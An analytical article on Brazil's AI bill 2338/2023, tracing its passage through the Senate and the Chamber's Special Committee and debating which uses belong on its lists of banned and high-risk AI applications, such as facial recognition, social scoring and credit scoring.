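# Risk classification and prohibited uses in Brazil's AI bill: the debate in the Chamber of Deputies Special Committee

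## The bill, its risk categories and the Chamber committee

Bill 2338/2023 is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It forbids AI uses that it classes as "excessive risk" (*risco excessivo*) and attaches extra duties to those it classes as "high risk" (*alto risco*). The Federal Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Brazilian Congress, received it in March 2025 and gave it to a temporary Special Committee, which started work that May. As of early December 2026, the bill is still with the committee.

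Much of the argument in the Chamber is about which uses belong on which list, and the stakes depend on the legal consequences of each label.

### What follows from each category

A risk-based law sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. The same language model can write a birthday invitation or rank job applicants, but only the second use would bring heavy obligations. In its report on the Senate vote, Brasil de Fato (2024) described risk levels based on a tool's effects on human life and fundamental rights, each with its own rules.

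At least some companies accept this approach, though they may still want a shorter list. At a committee seminar in Fortaleza in November 2025, an IBM Brazil executive asked for rules based on the risk of the use rather than the type of industry, according to *Informação Técnica*, a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants.

Article 13 of the bill covers excessive risk. It prohibits developing, deploying or using a system for the purposes it lists, with some exceptions set out in the article. For example, the bill would forbid a city government from scoring every resident's social behaviour and moving people with low scores down the queue for public housing, however thoroughly the system was tested and documented.

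Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as software that filters CVs. A company may use such software, but the company and the developer must document the system, test it for reliability and discriminatory results, and arrange for human oversight. High-risk systems also require an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on people's rights. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request that a person review it.

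The maker of a system on neither list, such as a spam filter, does not have to carry out an impact assessment. Some general rules still apply, including the ban on unlawful discrimination and people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Data protection and consumer law also apply.

The bill lets an "AI agent" (*agente de IA*) make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk category before release. The term means a developer, distributor or deployer, not an autonomous program. A new national system of AI regulation, the SIA, would provide public oversight, with Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinating the sector regulators. For violations, the authorities could issue warnings, suspend a system or impose fines. The Senate's text caps a fine at R$50 million per violation and, for a company, at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

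Small edits to the lists in articles 13 and 14 can have large effects. Moving a use from article 13 to article 14 makes it legal. Deleting a use from article 14 removes the mandatory impact assessment and the affected person's right to a human review.

### From the jurists' commission to the Senate vote

The bill began with a commission of legal experts that the Senate set up in 2022. According to the Senado Federal transcript of its first meeting, the commission's task was to draft a single text to replace three earlier AI bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, turned the commission's draft into a bill in May 2023. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) proposed national rules to protect fundamental rights and ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable. The Senate later replaced that text, so its article numbers don't reliably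 match those in the current bill.

The CTIA, the Senate's temporary committee on AI, rewrote the bill with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur (*relator*), the member who drafts a committee's report. Gomes led 12 public hearings, according to SEESP's *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, a briefing from a São Paulo engineers' union. According to the official history in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the committee postponed its decision in July 2024 and again on 3 December. Gomes presented four revised versions between July and 5 December, when the committee approved a substitute (*substitutivo*), a full replacement text. The committee accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part. During the negotiations, the senators also removed content recommendation by online platforms from the high-risk list.

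The full Senate passed the substitute five days later without a roll call. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The near-unanimity is weak evidence that senators agreed on the details, since the party groups had made a deal beforehand and the vote came under an urgency procedure. The Senate sent the final text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

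### The Special Committee

Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, created the Special Committee in April 2025. The founding act, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025), provides for 34 full members and 34 alternates, with one full seat rotating among small parties. On 29 April, Motta filled 30 of the full seats. The Liberal Party of former president Jair Bolsonaro held six and the federation around President Lula's Workers' Party held five. Ten other parties, most of them in the centre or on the right, shared the remaining 19. Neither the Liberal Party nor the federation can therefore pass a report without votes from these other parties.

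Those parties hold the committee's two leading posts. Luísa Canziani, of the Social Democratic Party (PSD), is chair, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas (PP), is rapporteur. The committee elected Canziani unanimously on 20 May 2025, according to a blog post by the company Brownpipe. Earlier that month, she told Congresso em Foco (2025) that the Chamber wanted a more technical and plural debate than the Senate's, divided by segment. Ribeiro's post matters more for the two lists because the committee votes on what the rapporteur presents, and he can recommend the Senate's text as it stands, amend it or write a substitute.

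The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the committee's work plan, scheduled ten hearings from 10 June to 9 September 2025, followed by seminars in Brazil's five regions and one international seminar. Ribeiro had until 25 November to deliver the report, and the committee was to debate and vote on it before the end of the year. No hearing focused mainly on the lists in articles 13 and 14. The closest were the opening session on concepts and regulatory models and two sessions on fundamental rights, whose agenda included the potential risks of AI systems.

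In practice, the first phase ran to 12 meetings and ended on 30 September. Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, followed all of them for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. They excluded the first meeting, where members settled the work plan, and classified the outside speakers at the other 11 by sector. By their count, 33.1% of these speakers came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community.

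These percentages add up to only 97.4%. The study's own hearing-by-hearing figures give 17.6% for the technical and scientific community, which brings the total to 100%. The percentages are also averages across eleven hearings, so a hearing with few speakers counts as much as one with many, and the results do not show each sector's share of all speakers.

The averages also obscure large differences between hearings. Civil society supplied 80% of the speakers at the second copyright hearing and none at four others, on competitiveness, infrastructure (two sessions) and AI in public services. Without the two copyright hearings, its average share drops to about 13%. At the three early hearings closest to the question of risk categories, civil society averaged about 30% and the private sector about 35%. But Rodrigues and colleagues did not examine whether each organisation that appeared as civil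 society was independent of corporate interests, and they note that some speakers had ties to more than one sector.

The same study found that speakers worried about legal uncertainty in the definition of excessive risk and the classification of systems. The regional seminars had a different purpose. At the first one, on 10 October, Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil.

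### The missed dates

Special committees usually have the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to finish, and the Chamber can extend that deadline, as Congresso em Foco (2025) explained when Motta announced the committee. The bill also had priority status, according to Correio Braziliense's *Entre a inovação e o limite* (2025), but neither the deadline nor that status has produced a quick result.

The first date missed was 25 November 2025. The day before, the committee was still holding its seminar in Fortaleza. André Lucas Fernandes, speaking there for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital-rights organisations, urged Congress to vote soon to avoid lobbying in an election year. He also rejected the charge that the bill is too rigid and called it more flexible than the European model, according to Carneiro and Fernandes. No report appeared that month,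 and a vote was then expected in the spring of 2026.

That date passed as well. On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, gave the Speaker's reasons: Ribeiro had not finished the report, overdue items were blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* presented the Senate talks in its headline as a condition for the vote. This condition is more telling than the other two reasons, which are ordinary delays, because it means that a finished report alone would not be enough to bring the bill to the floor.

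Brazil's general elections in October 2026 passed without a vote on the bill. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. The Chamber considers attached proposals together with the main bill, and the rapporteur can draw on them when writing a substitute text.

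### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Ribeiro has spoken publicly about AI several times since the elections, but there has been no sign of a finished text. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, covered a business conference in Brasília on 11 November and still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur. Ribeiro argued there that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology and that governance models need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates. Although he did not say so, that could mean shorter lists in the law and more power for regulators to revise them.

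Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, gives a more hostile account. The article, from 27 November, is mainly about a separate bill on competition in digital markets, but it presents Ribeiro, the rapporteur, as a supporter of looser AI obligations. It also quotes the director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, who accuses him of working to strip AI regulation of its substance. Nobody outside the negotiations can check that accusation against specific provisions until Ribeiro publishes a text.

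Ribeiro later appeared at a forum in Brasília on 25 November (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança durante fórum*, 2026) and at a panel on the legal aspects of AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 3 December (PB Agora, *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global*, 2026).

None of this coverage mentions a published report, a substitute, a committee vote or a date for one. The bill is therefore most likely still in the Special Committee, waiting for Ribeiro's report, and the Senate's text of December 2024 is probably still the only version that either house has approved. This inference is based on press coverage, not an official notice, but the press would probably have reported a substitute to such a prominent bill.

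### What happens if the Chamber changes the text

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber for revision under article 65 of the Constitution, which gives the deputies three options. If they approve the text unchanged, it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto all or part of it. If they reject it, Congress shelves it. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, where it began, and the senators make the final decision in Congress before the text goes to the president.

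In that final round, Senate rules treat a substitute from the Chamber as a series of amendments, which senators can accept or reject individually but cannot rewrite. If the Chamber struck CV-screening software from the high-risk list, for example, the Senate could accept the change, which would remove the extra duties, or reject it and keep its own 2024 wording. It could not adopt a compromise covering only large employers. Any such compromise would already have to be in the Chamber's text, which gives Motta a practical reason to seek agreement with the Senate before the Chamber votes.

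The Senate has the last word because of a choice it made in 2024. It passed Pacheco's bill and shelved earlier ones, including Bill 21/2020, which had started in the Chamber and which the deputies had approved in 2021. If the senators had amended that bill instead, the Chamber would now have the last word.

The committee is under some time pressure because Congress's ordinary year ends on 22 December and the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber archives most unfinished business when a legislature ends but exempts bills that came from the Senate, so Bill 2338/2023 would carry over to the new Congress. The Special Committee would lapse, as temporary committees do at the end of a legislature, and the next Speaker would have to create a new one or find another way to bring the bill to the floor.

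## The uses the bill would ban

Article 13 forbids developing, implementing or using AI systems in seven situations. Four cover systems "with the purpose of" manipulating people into harmful behaviour, exploiting their vulnerabilities, predicting crime from character or past conduct, or producing child sexual abuse material. The other three cover social scoring by public authorities, autonomous weapons, and real-time biometric identification in public places. No later draft of the article is public, so all the proposed changes are based on the Senate's wording.

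At a committee hearing on 16 September 2025, Ribeiro said that the "excessive risk" category should be renamed "unacceptable risk" (*risco inaceitável*), according to Carneiro and Fernandes. He was responding to an IBM executive who had asked for a clearer risk classification. "Unacceptable risk" is the usual label for the practices that the European Union bans, but adopting it would not change which uses the Brazilian bill bans. The label would also fit facial recognition badly, since article 13 bans live use in public places except in four sets of circumstances.

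The ban on "developing" these systems is narrower than it seems, because Article 1 exempts research, testing and development until a system reaches the market or enters service. A laboratory could apparently build a forbidden system as long as it never released it. In *Complementação de voto*, a late-2024 supplement to the Senate rapporteur's report, Gomes rejected an amendment that would have exempted the design and development stages, arguing that the law should apply to every phase of AI. The draft attached to that supplement still contains the exemption for work before release, though it does not cover testing in real conditions.

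### Manipulation, vulnerability and intent

The ban on manipulation covers systems whose purpose is to induce behaviour in a way that harms the person's or someone else's health, safety or other fundamental rights. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers systems that use a weakness, such as a person's age or disability, with "the objective or the effect" of inducing harmful behaviour.

In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a paper prepared for the Special Committee in August 2025, Coalizão Direitos na Rede objects to the words "with the purpose of". The coalition argues that they tie the ban to a developer's intention, which is subjective and hard to prove, when the law should be concerned with the damage.

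How much this matters depends on the item. If a betting app detects compulsive gamblers and sends them offers late at night, the company has to intend to exploit their weakness, but it doesn't have to intend the harm, because the word "effect" covers unintended harm. The app's targeting rules could prove the intent to exploit. Intent is also easy to show for crime prediction, since a vendor that sells software for scoring people's risk of offending states that purpose in its marketing.

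The manipulation item is less clear. On one reading, it applies only if a company intends to cause harm, and almost no company does. On another, the company only has to intend to influence behaviour, with harm as the result, so the ban could cover ordinary alcohol advertising. CDR's replacement text drops the purpose requirement but limits the item to systems that use subliminal techniques. That would solve the second problem, but the ban would not cover a chatbot that openly urged a teenager to stop eating.

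### Sexual abuse material

CDR's objection is strongest on the ban concerning child sexual abuse material. Article 13 bans systems whose purpose is to enable people to produce or spread such material, or to make it easier to create. CDR points out that the ban would not cover a tool that can generate these images but was not built for that purpose.

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society, made the same point in a technical note of March 2026. Its example was a real product, Grok, which generated non-consensual abuse images on a large scale. In CGI.br's view, the current wording would not cover Grok because Elon Musk's company xAI did not design the chatbot to do this.

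Such a company would still have obligations under the bill, because the first paragraph after the list requires developers to take measures against forbidden uses of their systems. A company with weak safeguards could face a fine or a suspension. Brazil's existing criminal law on abuse material would also still apply. But the bill lacks a clear basis for treating the product itself as forbidden.

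An earlier Senate draft, which Gomes presented in late 2024, gave abuse material its own item, covering any system that enabled its production "regardless of the AI agent's intent". The version the Senate passed again limits the ban to systems "with the purpose of" producing such material. Restoring the earlier item would address CDR's objection, but it could go too far. Almost any powerful image generator can produce abuse material if someone gets past its safeguards, so the item, read literally, would ban general-purpose tools even if their developers were careful.

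CGI.br proposes something in between, and I think it is the better of the two fixes on offer.

Under CGI.br's amendment, the authorities could reclassify a system as excessive risk and ban it if they prove in an enforcement case that its developer has repeatedly failed to curb forbidden uses. They would have to establish what the developer did, which is easier than establishing what it intended. The amendment would also let regulators add individual systems to the bans, whereas articles 15 and 16 only let them add to the high-risk list. To correct what it regards as a drafting error, CGI.br would also limit the developers' duty to the four purpose-based items. A camera supplier would then have no duty to prevent illegal live facial recognition, which is probably not what CGI.br intends.

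CGI.br also wants a new ban on systems for making nude or sexual images of people without their express consent. It cites a 2025 survey by the online-safety organisation Safernet Brasil, which found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims across ten states, and a separate analysis in which women made up over 90% of targets. The case for covering adults is sound, but the phrase "with the purpose of" would also limit the new item, so it would not cover a product like Grok either unless the Chamber accepted the change on repeated failures.

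At the September hearing, Ribeiro said that child sexual abuse material should carry the same heavy punishment whether or not someone used AI to make it. This is a reasonable principle for sentencing offenders, but it doesn't settle what the law should require of the company that supplied the tool.

### Crime prediction and emotion recognition

Article 13 bans assessing the personality, characteristics or past behaviour of individuals or groups to estimate their risk of committing crimes or other infractions, or of reoffending. Article 14, item X, lists a very similar use as high risk, and therefore legal. Administrative authorities may use AI in investigations to predict "the occurrence or recurrence of an actual or potential infraction" from profiles of individuals.

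Article 13 appears to forbid a tax agency from using software that scores shop owners on their past conduct to predict who will evade tax again, while article 14 appears to allow it with an impact assessment. The words "potential infraction" make it difficult to reconcile the two articles by confining item X to investigations that are already open. Distinguishing crimes from administrative offences doesn't reconcile them either, because the ban covers both.

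CGI.br would delete prediction from item X, leaving assessment of the credibility of evidence as the only high-risk use listed there. Its main objection is that predicting that a particular person will offend conflicts with the presumption of innocence, a problem better software cannot fix. It also warns of a feedback loop, in which groups that police have historically associated with violence attract more surveillance.

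CDR wants to move profile-based prediction to article 13 and cites ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. That evidence concerns criminal courts, so it has little bearing on tax or environmental inspectors. The contradiction is still reason enough to amend item X, and CGI.br's proposed deletion would resolve it without adding a ban. Neither change would clearly cover software that predicts where crime will happen without profiling anyone.

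Emotion recognition is also on the high-risk list, under item XI. CDR would ban it in public or "semi-open" places, except in therapy with informed consent and direct human supervision. It argues that facial features don't reliably reveal emotions and that people express feelings differently across cultures. It compares the practice to the work of Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise criminals by their bodies.

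If the scientific objection is right, it also counts against the therapeutic exception, since a clinic's software would read faces no better than a shop's. If item XI is removed, the proposed wording might also leave emotion recognition in private settings, such as online sales calls, on neither list. An employer that analysed faces in job interviews would still have high-risk duties under the separate item on recruitment.

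### Social scoring

The bill bans social scoring only when several conditions are all met. Social scoring could involve a city ranking applicants for a rent subsidy and deducting points for unpaid fines and neighbours' complaints, or a company scoring its customers' conduct and refusing to serve those with the lowest scores.

| Condition in article 13 | City's subsidy score | Company's customer score |
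|---|---|---|
| A public authority does the scoring | Yes | No |
| It uses social behaviour or personality | Yes | Yes |
| It produces a "universal score" | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| The score affects access to goods, services or public policies | Yes | Yes |
| The scoring is "illegitimate or disproportionate" | For a court to decide | For a court to decide |
| Result | Possibly banned | Not banned |

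In its defence, the city could argue that a score for one subsidy is not universal. The definitions in Gomes's draft leave unclear whether "universal" means a score for every resident or one that follows a person from service to service. The city could also argue that deducting points for unpaid fines is legitimate and proportionate. If it used only income and household size, it would not be scoring behaviour, and the system would instead be high risk as a tool for deciding eligibility for public services.

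The ban does not apply to private scoring, so the company does not need either defence. High-risk duties might still apply if the score controlled access to an essential service. If a city bought the score and used it to allocate housing, the ban could apply to that use because the city is a public authority.

CGI.br would strike the words "illegitimate or disproportionate". It argues that this condition could become a loophole, and that universal scoring for access to public services is always illegitimate because it makes constitutional rights depend on good behaviour. Removing the words would eliminate the city's second defence but not its first, and would not change how the bill treats private scoring.

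### Autonomous weapons

Gomes's draft defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This would cover a drone that chooses a person and fires, but not one that flies itself and waits for an operator to approve each shot. The definition does not mention lethal force, so it seems to include a police robot that fires rubber bullets at people it has selected.

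Article 1 of the same draft exempts AI "developed and used solely and exclusively" for national defence. This exempts the armed forces, the most likely users of such weapons, but not police forces, prisons or private security companies. A weapon that the army later lent to the police would probably lose the exemption because of the word "exclusively". It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a Brazilian manufacturer selling to another country's army.

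Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the committee in September 2025 that facial recognition algorithms used in public services can also identify military targets, and that their use determines the risk.

Sellers of such weapons may escape the ban as well. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups, commenting on the CTIA's preliminary draft, asked the senators to ban developing and distributing all excessive-risk systems, as well as using them. They argued that article 13 loses its justification if companies can still build and distribute systems with intolerable risks. The Senate's final text bans development but not distribution, so a dealer who imports and resells a forbidden system could argue that they did not develop, implement or use it. Adding distribution would close that gap, though the defence exemption would still limit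 the ban far more.

### Live facial recognition

Article 13 bans real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The bill allows it for:

- criminal inquiries and prosecutions, with a prior court order, reasonable signs that the suspect took part in the offence, and no other way to obtain the evidence (minor offences do not qualify);
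- searches for crime victims and missing people, and serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants or restrictions that a court has ordered.

Only the first exception requires a judge to approve the use in advance. For all four, the use must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and a public official must review the match.

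CGI.br argues that these limits can't work because nobody can switch the cameras on only for the permitted cases. To catch a crime in progress or recognise someone with an outstanding warrant, the system has to scan everyone all the time. The argument is convincing for those two exceptions but weaker for a missing child, since police could search for the child's face around one bus station for a few hours.

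This drafting problem matters in practice because facial recognition is already widely used. CGI.br cites December 2025 figures from O Panóptico, a monitoring project of the research centre CESeC, that show 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, with about 87 million people potentially under surveillance. It also cites Buenos Aires, where a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives gave access to information on some 10 million people.

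CDR wants a ban without exceptions for public security, mainly because of wrongful matches and their effect on Black Brazilians. Its examples include a man police detained by mistake at a stadium, a woman they took away in a police van, and an elderly man in São Paulo whom the software confused with a fugitive rapist. O Jacaré's *estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) describes the case of Bastos, a Black man in Sergipe who is apparently the man from the stadium. Public reaction to his case led the state government to suspend police use of the technology.

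Individual cases can't show how often the systems fail, but the same article quotes a study by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office, which found that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition involved a mistaken identification. This can happen even when the software is right about nearly every face. If cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted, and wrongly match one innocent person in 1,000, they will flag about 100 innocent people and at most 20 wanted ones, so at least five in six alerts will be wrong. Better software would reduce the errors, but false alerts will always be a problem when police search large crowds for a few people.

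Supporters of the exceptions can answer that an alert is only a reason to check. Officers cannot memorise thousands of faces, and a quick look at someone's documents may be justified if it helps police find a kidnapped child or a dangerous fugitive. This argument depends largely on police checking before they detain anyone, and CDR's cases suggest that they sometimes don't. In rejecting an amendment on AI in the courts, Gomes made the related point that human operators may trust a system's results too much. Judging the benefits also requires knowing how many people the police found only because of live recognition. According to CGI.br, the CESeC study found little evidence that the technology achieves its stated aims.

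Some legislators want even fewer limits. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed deleting the ban, but Gomes refused, citing errors that mainly affect marginalised groups. Ribeiro seems closer to Mecias de Jesus. In late November 2025 he called the Senate's text "too restrictive", according to Ground News' *Facial Recognition* (2025), which summarises a Folha de S.Paulo report. In *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), Transparência Brasil joined CDR and the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") in opposing his plan to loosen the rules. The four exceptions already cover most of what police want from live recognition, so loosening them could mean dropping the court order or lowering the two-year threshold.

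CDR and CGI.br also say that the exceptions create a legal vacuum, because the bill does not list the permitted uses as high risk. This is partly right. Gomes's draft requires an impact assessment before public bodies use biometric systems to identify people, but the clause is in an article on high-risk systems, so whether it covers police cameras could be disputed. Listing the permitted uses in article 14 would settle that question even if the Chamber kept every exception.

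The two organisations share a criticism but propose different alternatives. CDR's wording removes the exceptions but limits the ban to public security, so it would no longer cover a shopping centre that identified customers for marketing. CGI.br's version keeps the ban for all purposes and removes the exceptions from the article. However, it lets regulators create new ones for policing and missing people after public consultation and under a specific law, which makes it closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban.

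According to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*, Bill 526/2025, a separate proposal introduced in the Chamber on 18 February 2025, would also ban mass surveillance unless a judge approves it. It would prohibit AI-generated disinformation, discriminatory models, and rulings by courts or public bodies that software makes without human review. The surveillance ban could cover more than biometrics, but a judge could authorise the crowd scanning that CDR wants to end. The disinformation ban would require someone to decide what is false, which article 13 does not.

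## The high-risk list and proposals to narrow or widen it

Article 14 of the Senate's text classifies twelve uses of AI as high risk. Much of the debate in the Chamber is about the conditions and exceptions attached to most of them.

| High-risk use | Condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control, water and electricity | Relevant risk to people's physical safety and to essential services; the system must be decisive |
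| Selecting, grading and monitoring students | The system must be decisive; monitoring purely for security is exempt |
| Hiring, promoting, dismissing and evaluating workers | None |
| Granting, reviewing or withdrawing private and public services | The service must be essential |
| Prioritising calls to emergency services | None |
| Helping judges investigate facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks are exempt |
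| Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Relevant risk to physical safety |
| Helping with medical diagnosis and procedures | Relevant risk to physical and mental health |
| Police analysis of large datasets to find behavioural patterns and profiles | None |
| Administrative investigations, including predicting infractions | None |
| Emotion recognition | Systems that only confirm a person's identity are exempt |
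| Immigration and border control | None |

The article's opening words add a general condition that classification must take into account the probability and severity of harm to the people affected, "under regulation". A closing paragraph exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result.

Some of these qualifiers match an amendment in the Federal Senate's files that proposed adding probability and severity to the opening line and "relevant risk" to the infrastructure item. An earlier draft of the list therefore had fewer qualifiers. Conexis, the telecom companies' association, is now asking the Chamber to narrow the infrastructure item further.

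### How a system gets its label

Under article 12, a company can choose whether to carry out a preliminary assessment before it releases an AI system, such as software that marks suspected tumours on X-rays. Doing the assessment counts as good practice, which may help the company if an authority later penalises it and may give it priority in conformity assessments.

The company then checks the list. Its software helps with diagnosis, and a missed tumour is a relevant risk to a patient's health, so the software is high risk. A program that only sorted the images by date would probably be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Skipping the preliminary assessment would not change either result, because the duties depend on what the system is used for.

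Regulators can also add uses to the list. The criteria in article 15 include a system's potential for harm, its impact on vulnerable people and whether the damage is reversible. They also include risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression and the democratic process. Gomes kept these risks in the text despite an amendment to delete them.

Under Article 16, regulators must allow public participation and analyse the regulatory impact before adding a use to the high-risk list. Affected industries can comment, and there may be a transition period. In December 2024 Gomes strengthened the regulators' duty to give reasons, to limit their discretion. But he refused to close the list, arguing that a fixed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose unlisted systems were just as risky.

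### Do the article 15 criteria also narrow the list?

At the hearing on 16 September 2025, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brazil interpreted article 15 as qualifying article 14. In his view, being on the list is not enough to make a system high risk, because its potential for harm, the reversibility of the damage and the other criteria must also be considered.

If the list is decisive, a bakery that uses software to filter CVs for one seasonal job is using a high-risk system. If Goudinho is right, the bakery could argue that the software is not high risk because losing a few weeks' work is a small and reversible harm. If that argument held, a rejected applicant would lose the right to a human review. The bakery might never have to put the argument in writing, because the preliminary assessment is optional.

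Coalizão Direitos na Rede describes article 15 as a set of criteria for updating the list and classifying new uses, which suggests that the criteria don't affect uses already on it. Gomes described them more broadly, as a basis for "regulation" as well as for identifying new high-risk uses. His explanation and the words "under regulation" in article 14 suggest a middle reading, in which regulators can use the criteria to write detailed rules about listed uses but companies can't use them to exempt themselves. That is probably the best reading of the text, but a law with fines of up to R$50 million should state it explicitly.

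Goudinho asked for minimum standards for elastic terms such as "harmful potential" and "reversibility", and for scales of severity or probability like those used in risk management. The hearing summary by Carneiro and Fernandes doesn't describe the scales further, but a common method multiplies a severity score by a probability score. On five-point scales, a diagnostic tool that could miss a tumour might score 5 for severity and 2 for probability, which gives 10. A tool that could recommend the wrong shoes might score 1 and 4, which gives 4. With a threshold of 8, only the diagnostic tool would be high risk.

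Such a scale would make decisions easier to predict and to challenge, but multiplying severity by probability can give rare disasters too low a score. A system that could kill someone but almost never fails would score 5 × 1 = 5 and fall below the threshold. Regulators could avoid this by treating any potentially fatal use as high risk. An average probability can also hide a much higher error rate for a minority group.

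IBM also asked that classification consider a company's capacity to mitigate risks. This request is weaker, because the high-risk duties exist largely to make companies test their systems and reduce the risks. If a company could avoid the category by promising good safeguards, nobody would be required to check those safeguards.

Ribeiro agreed that definitions should be precise rather than elastic, and said the committee would review the text article by article. He did not endorse the scales. Others in business also want more certainty. In its study of the Senate's text, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, stresses the need for clear regulation. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warns that the bill as it stands could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it promises.

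### One language model, two uses

Goudinho also gave the example of a company that offers a large language model through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. If a shop uses the model to answer customers' questions and a clinic uses it to help diagnose patients, only the clinic's system is high risk.

Goudinho was less concerned about the label than about who must do the algorithmic impact assessment. Article 25 makes both developers and deployers responsible for it, but the developer may know nothing about the clinic's patients or how much its doctors rely on the answers. He wanted developers to give deployers the information they need to make a good assessment, but did not ask for developers to be exempt.

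This division of labour is sensible because the developer can report how often the model invents facts or how it performs in Portuguese, while the clinic can test it on its own cases. The Chamber would still have to make the developer's part a binding duty, because a clinic can't assess a model if the developer refuses to answer questions.

The shop's software could also become high risk without any change to its code, for example if a pharmacy took over the chatbot and started using it to diagnose customers. Several senators proposed that a change of purpose alone should not alter an AI agent's role under the bill, but Gomes rejected the idea because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. The pharmacy could therefore take on duties that had previously belonged to someone else.

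### Telecom networks

Marcos Ferrari, head of Conexis, told the committee that telecom networks are critical infrastructure but that managing them with AI is not high risk. He gave the example of software that redirects traffic when part of a network fails or demand surges, such as during a surgical operation or when a crowd gathers. In his view, this improves the service and does not affect fundamental rights.

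Conexis would limit the infrastructure item to traffic control, water and electricity. The current wording gives these only as examples, so it could also cover telecoms. However, the item applies only to safety devices that are decisive and pose a relevant risk to people, which already excludes most software for balancing network traffic. Ferrari's surgery example also weakens his case, because software that wrongly gives low priority to a connection that surgeons or ambulance crews depend on could hurt someone.

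The association's other proposals go much further. One would exclude the whole telecom sector from the law. Another would exempt any system that runs only on an organisation's "operational data", defined as information related to its operations and confined to its internal systems or databases. A supermarket could argue that its records of cashiers' speed, breaks and absences fit that definition. Software that used those records to choose whom to dismiss might then be exempt from the whole law, including the duties for high-risk employment systems. Accepting the case for network management would not require the Chamber to accept this exemption.

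### Public benefits

The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services wants to narrow the item on essential services. Its representative, Renan Gaya, proposed classifying a system as high risk only if it acts with a high degree of autonomy and is the determining factor in a final decision that could restrict someone's rights. A later regulation or specific law would define which services are essential.

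The answer matters to the ministry because public bodies already use AI. Gaya said that 42 of them had 117 systems in operation, and that states and municipalities vary widely in their capacity to comply. A small town may struggle to produce an impact assessment for a tool that only helps staff find missing documents. Gaya suggested giving smaller municipalities the flexibility the bill already offers startups and small companies.

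But the two conditions together would exclude many important systems. Suppose software marks disability claims as "probably ineligible" and an official confirms 200 of these results a day. The software is not highly autonomous, because the official signs every refusal, but the official has little time to disagree. Gaya also proposed limiting the right to human review to fully automated decisions with relevant legal effects. Where AI only supports an official, citizens would get an explanation of the criteria and of how the system generally works. A claimant refused in this way could lose both the safeguards for high-risk systems and the right to human review.

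The Chamber could keep the test of whether the software is decisive and drop the autonomy test. Regulators could then look at what happens in practice. If officials accept 99% of the software's recommendations, it is hard to argue that it is only advisory. The change would also affect companies, because the same item covers essential private services. An insurer could otherwise avoid the high-risk duties by putting an employee at the end of an automated process.

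### Credit scoring

CDR wants to put credit scoring back on the list. It cites studies showing a high risk of unfair discrimination and argues that people need credit to exercise other rights. Credit scoring was already missing from the Senate committee's draft in May 2024, months before the final negotiations over online platforms. At the time, the consumer organisation Idec (2024) called its absence a legislative gap.

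It is unclear why the senators dropped credit scoring from the high-risk list. The best argument for leaving it out is that Brazil already regulates it. The 2011 law on credit registries lets consumers learn the main factors behind their risk analysis, and both that law and the data protection law let them request a review of automated decisions. Lenders could reasonably object to a second set of rules that largely overlaps with these.

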